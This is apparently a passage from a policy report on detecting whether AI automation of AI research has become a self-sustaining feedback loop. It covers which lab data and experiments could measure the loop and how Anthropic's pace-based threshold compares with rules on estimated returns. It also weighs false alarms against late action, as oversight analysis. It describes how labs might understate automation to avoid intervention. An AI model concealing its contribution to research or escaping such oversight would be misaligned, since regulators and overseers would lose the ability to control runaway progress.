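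Nearly a year of new data has made the second possibility less likely, at least at Anthropic, where the pace has risen. The data do little to decide between the first and the third, because Naam's comparison with companies' internal work is a version of the first and Lifland and colleagues' forecast is a version of the third. None of the three requires r to be above one. A steady doubling every three and a half months multiplies the time horizon by more than ten each year, so a horizon of one day would grow to two weeks in one year and several months in two.

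## Measurements and trigger rules for an ambiguous acceleration

The pace of progress at Anthropic fits a fading feedback loop about as well as an explosive one. To tell them apart sooner, analysts would have to measure the parts of the loop separately, and the companies already hold much of the data. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining growth is that the product of three numbers exceeds one, and they list the data that companies could feasibly share to determine each number.

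### Data that companies already hold

The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. To measure efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which outsiders can only estimate. To measure input, they ask for spending on experiments and on running AI, and for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. A company could instead publish its total research spending, but it would have to build its own price index, because chip prices fall quickly and wages do not.

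Near the threshold, the fraction has to be measured very precisely. To tell r = 0.9 from 1.05, or 1.05 from 1.2, by two standard errors, an analyst needs each growth rate to within about 5 per cent. For software that triples every year, that means narrowing the rate to between 2.8-fold and 3.2-fold, whereas published estimates run from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for the whole development process. With steady growth and quarterly readings as noisy as those assumed earlier, measuring one growth rate that well takes about four and a half years. If a company's own records cut the error of each reading to a third of that, it takes about two years. Both are shorter than the eight and a half years needed to detect an r of 1.05 from the curve alone. Far from the threshold, about a year of readings is enough to tell an r of 0.5 from an r of 2.

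The second number is the extra research effort a company gets from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it as the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of it. This assumes the company spends its money where it gains most. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies.

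On their figures, the loop sustains itself if each point adds about 15 per cent to research effort. With γ in that range, running AI would have to take between half and all of the research budget, or between a quarter and a half if software really improves tenfold a year. Anthropic engineers' reports imply a gain of 9 per cent a point, which would require a share of 30 to 60 per cent. The company could check this against its accounts, and a much lower share would suggest that the engineers overestimate their gains.

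The check is flawed, though, because a company's spending understates AI's effect while the company is still catching up with what AI can do. The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI gives to its own coding systems shows that its spending had not settled.

Cunningham and colleagues think the third number, the capability gained from better software, is the best measured. Their figure assumes that software and training compute are interchangeable, but this assumption fails if better algorithms help more in larger training runs. They therefore ask for efficiency measurements at several scales.

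The fourteen indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* overlap with this list. The table combines the two, keeping only the indicators that are relevant to the threshold.

| Measurement | What it pins down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of recent models | Growth of software efficiency | Many companies stopped disclosing it in 2024 |
| Compute needed for a fixed score, year by year | Growth of software efficiency | Mixes better algorithms with better data and larger runs |
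| Number and seniority of researchers | Growth of research input | Also moves with funding and the job market |
| Compute spent on running AI for research | Growth of research input, and the effect of capability on research | Commercially very sensitive |
| Compute as a share of research spending | How much weight labour has in research | Also rises with bigger training runs |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Effect of capability on research | Expensive, and results depend on the tasks |
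| Staff surveys | Effect of capability on research | Subjective |
| Efficiency at several training scales | Capability gained from better software | Needs large training runs |

Surveys are the easiest of these to run and probably the least useful. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

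Most of the indicators also lag, because they record automation that has already happened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes a worse case, in which AI does nearly all of the research but one human activity, such as setting its direction, holds back the rest. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the indicators. Benchmarks can give earlier notice, but they are becoming less useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

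### Experiments on the loop itself

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data, so they propose experiments. One would separate the contribution of better training data from that of better algorithms, since they think an explosion is less likely if most past progress came from data. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and record how much each group discovers, to show how far labour can replace compute. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, experiments can use less compute as software improves, and there is no need to cut the returns parameter to a third, as Ho and Whitfill otherwise do. But few organisations have enough compute for the third experiment, which needs as much as a frontier training run.

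Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the second experiment. A company could vary the amount of AI labour each team gets instead of the number of people. It could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, which would be cheaper still.

Those answers would be hard to use. Suppose labour and compute matter equally and λ is 0.5. If extra labour can always make up for some missing compute, the right answers are 19, 19 and 41 per cent. If ρ is −1, so that no amount of labour can more than double research input, they are 15, 15 and 41 per cent. No survey of managers is accurate enough to detect that four-point difference, which separates a loop with no ceiling from one that is about to hit a low ceiling. A question about ten times the labour would work better, because the answers would be 78 and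 35 per cent. AI labour is available in such quantities, so a company could also test this directly on a few teams instead of surveying managers.

Burtsev would repeat this kind of measurement across generations of models. On that account, the informative sign is whether gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains. A company could see that before its overall pace had changed much.

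### Disturbances that fade more slowly

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings of thresholds without measuring the underlying mechanism. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this approach in 2009. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so their fluctuations grow, which raises the variance, and each reading becomes more like the one before, which raises the autocorrelation.

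AI research should behave the same way if Burtsev's model is right. Suppose a lucky discovery puts software slightly ahead of its trend. Below the threshold the lead fades, but more slowly as r approaches one. The table shows how fast the lead fades when λ is 0.5, software triples each year and the loop has no delay.

| r | Time for half of a lead to fade | Correlation between one quarter's deviation and the next |
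|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 years | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 years | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 11 years | 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 24 years | 0.993 |

A few dozen model releases could not show this. Forty quarterly releases cover ten years, and in so short a record the usual estimate of the correlation is too low by about 0.1, nearly the whole difference between the correlations at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Analysts can correct for that bias, but a random error of about 0.03 remains, and the correlations at r = 0.9 and r = 0.95 differ by only 0.008. Telling those two apart would take more than four centuries of data. More frequent releases would hardly help, because precision depends on how many disturbances have had time to fade. At eight times today's pace it would still take about 60 years.

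Variance is no better a measure. In theory it is about four times as large at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.7, but disturbances at 0.9 last so long that ten years of data contain less than one independent reading. A single unusually large model, as Mythos may have been, would also raise the variance without any change in r. Measurement noise lowers the correlation between readings. If a company copied its rivals' discoveries, their lead would shrink, which would look like a fading feedback loop.

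The method also assumes that a system approaches its tipping point slowly compared with the time disturbances take to fade. AI may go from doing a small share of research to nearly all of it within a few years, so a loop could cross the threshold before earlier disturbances had faded. AI research also lacks the long records available for lakes and climates.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

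Companies and governments may therefore need a rule they can apply before r is known. Anthropic has one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

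An earlier version, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes, referred to compressing two years of progress at 2018–2024 rates into one. The new version may be slightly harder to meet, because the fastest sustained rate is at least as high as the average. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is based on usefulness, not pace. A model reaches it when its effect, relative to 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

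Within three months, people applying the Anthropic threshold reached different answers:

- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, said that the company had not met it. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.
- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.
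- In early November, in the filing that a company makes before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- Cotra, reading METR's assessment the same week, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, because METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace has wide error bars. The rule's wording allows further disagreement. The word "expect" means a forecast is enough to trigger the rule, and "plausibly" sets a low standard of proof, so a cautious company would trigger it early. The condition on causes is harder to apply. If part of the speed-up came from moving chips from other uses to running AI researchers, one reader could call that automation and another could call it an increase in inputs.

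Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and on how much research AI does, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed values at which those figures would trigger limits.

### How a pace rule behaves at r = 0.9, 1.05 and 1.2

A rule like Anthropic's trips when the pace of overall progress has doubled. If software supplied half of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to trip the rule. A sudden eightfold speed-up in software progress, Forethought's median estimate, would trip it on the first day, whatever the returns to research (r) were.

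Suppose, as before, that automation gradually raises the pace of software progress from 1.1 to 8 times today's over five years, before accounting for feedback or for ideas getting harder to find. The first two rows of the table show the results with λ at 0.5 and no limits to software. The last two rows describe a different rule, which triggers when the estimate of r is two standard errors above one. They assume that software triples each year and that the analyst measures the growth of software and of research input equally well.

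| | r = 0.9 | r = 1.05 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace rule trips | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Software has improved a thousandfold | 32 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Rule on estimated r trips, with readings as noisy as before | should not trip | 9 years | 3.8 years |
| Rule on estimated r trips, with a third of the error | should not trip | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |

The pace rule trips in all three cases, and we cannot tell from the dates which case holds. A loop with r = 0.9 would trip it in the same month as the loop with r = 1.05 if its automation took three and a half years instead of five. Even at r = 1, an initial speed-up of three or more is enough to trip the rule, which covers about 85 per cent of Forethought's range. Without any initial speed-up, the rule would give few false alarms but would be far too slow. It would never trip at r = 0.9, and would take about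 seven years to trip at r = 1.2 and 25 years at r = 1.05.

A rule on r makes far fewer false alarms, at least if analysts record research inputs properly. But on these figures it nearly always triggers after software has improved a thousandfold. At r = 1.2 with the better readings, the rule gains about a month and a half. Faster progress makes the readings more informative, so at three times today's pace the waits would roughly halve. However, the estimate of r would be too low, because growth is accelerating in this example.

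A pace rule could be combined with a second check a year later. By then, if automation has gone as assumed, overall progress would be about 2.2 times its old rate at r = 0.9, 3 times at r = 1.05 and 4.1 times at r = 1.2, which are large enough differences to notice. However, the thousandfold gain arrives within that year in every case, after seven months at r = 0.9 and after a little under a year at the other two values.

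### False alarms and late ones

The case for waiting is that the pace rule is triggered by feedback loops that would fade on their own. Slowing a leading company for a year reduces its revenue, may end its lead, and delays whatever good the technology would have done. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. If the feared explosion then did not happen, the next alarm would get less attention.

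How much of this counts as a false alarm depends on which danger someone is worried about. The loop at 0.9 does not explode, but its software still improves a thousandfold in under three years. Someone who acted only to prevent runaway growth would regret it, unlike someone worried about what AI could do after that much improvement.

On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues expect the costs of adjustment to rise with the speed of change, as they may have done for American workers when imports from China surged. Laws and regulators would fall behind, and a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between companies or states. They add that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. Unlike a company's pause, such capture might be impossible for a country to reverse.

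Suppose that acting late on a self-sustaining loop does k times as much harm as a false alarm. Acting is then the better choice if the probability that the loop sustains itself is above 1/(1 + k), which is 25 per cent if k is 3 and 9 per cent if k is 10. Current estimates of r put the probability near a half, so by this calculation a government should act when the pace rule is triggered unless it thinks false alarms do more harm. But the calculation treats acting as a single decision, which ignores the value of waiting if better evidence is on the way. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, which makes waiting riskier.

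A sensible compromise would match the response to the evidence. When the pace doubles, a company would have to give auditors its compute shares and spending, start the randomised trials, and begin work on safeguards that take years to build. These steps are much less of a burden than a halt and are useful even if the feedback loop fades. A halt would require stronger evidence, such as a measured gain per capability point above 15 per cent, or above whatever figure newer data implied.

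The other option is to put the burden of proof on the company. Restrictions would begin when the pace doubled and end if the company could show that its loop was too weak to sustain itself. This would give companies, which hold nearly all of the relevant data, a reason to produce it. At present they have reasons not to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a company afraid of government intervention could understate how much it has automated, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks in METR's assessment. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version.
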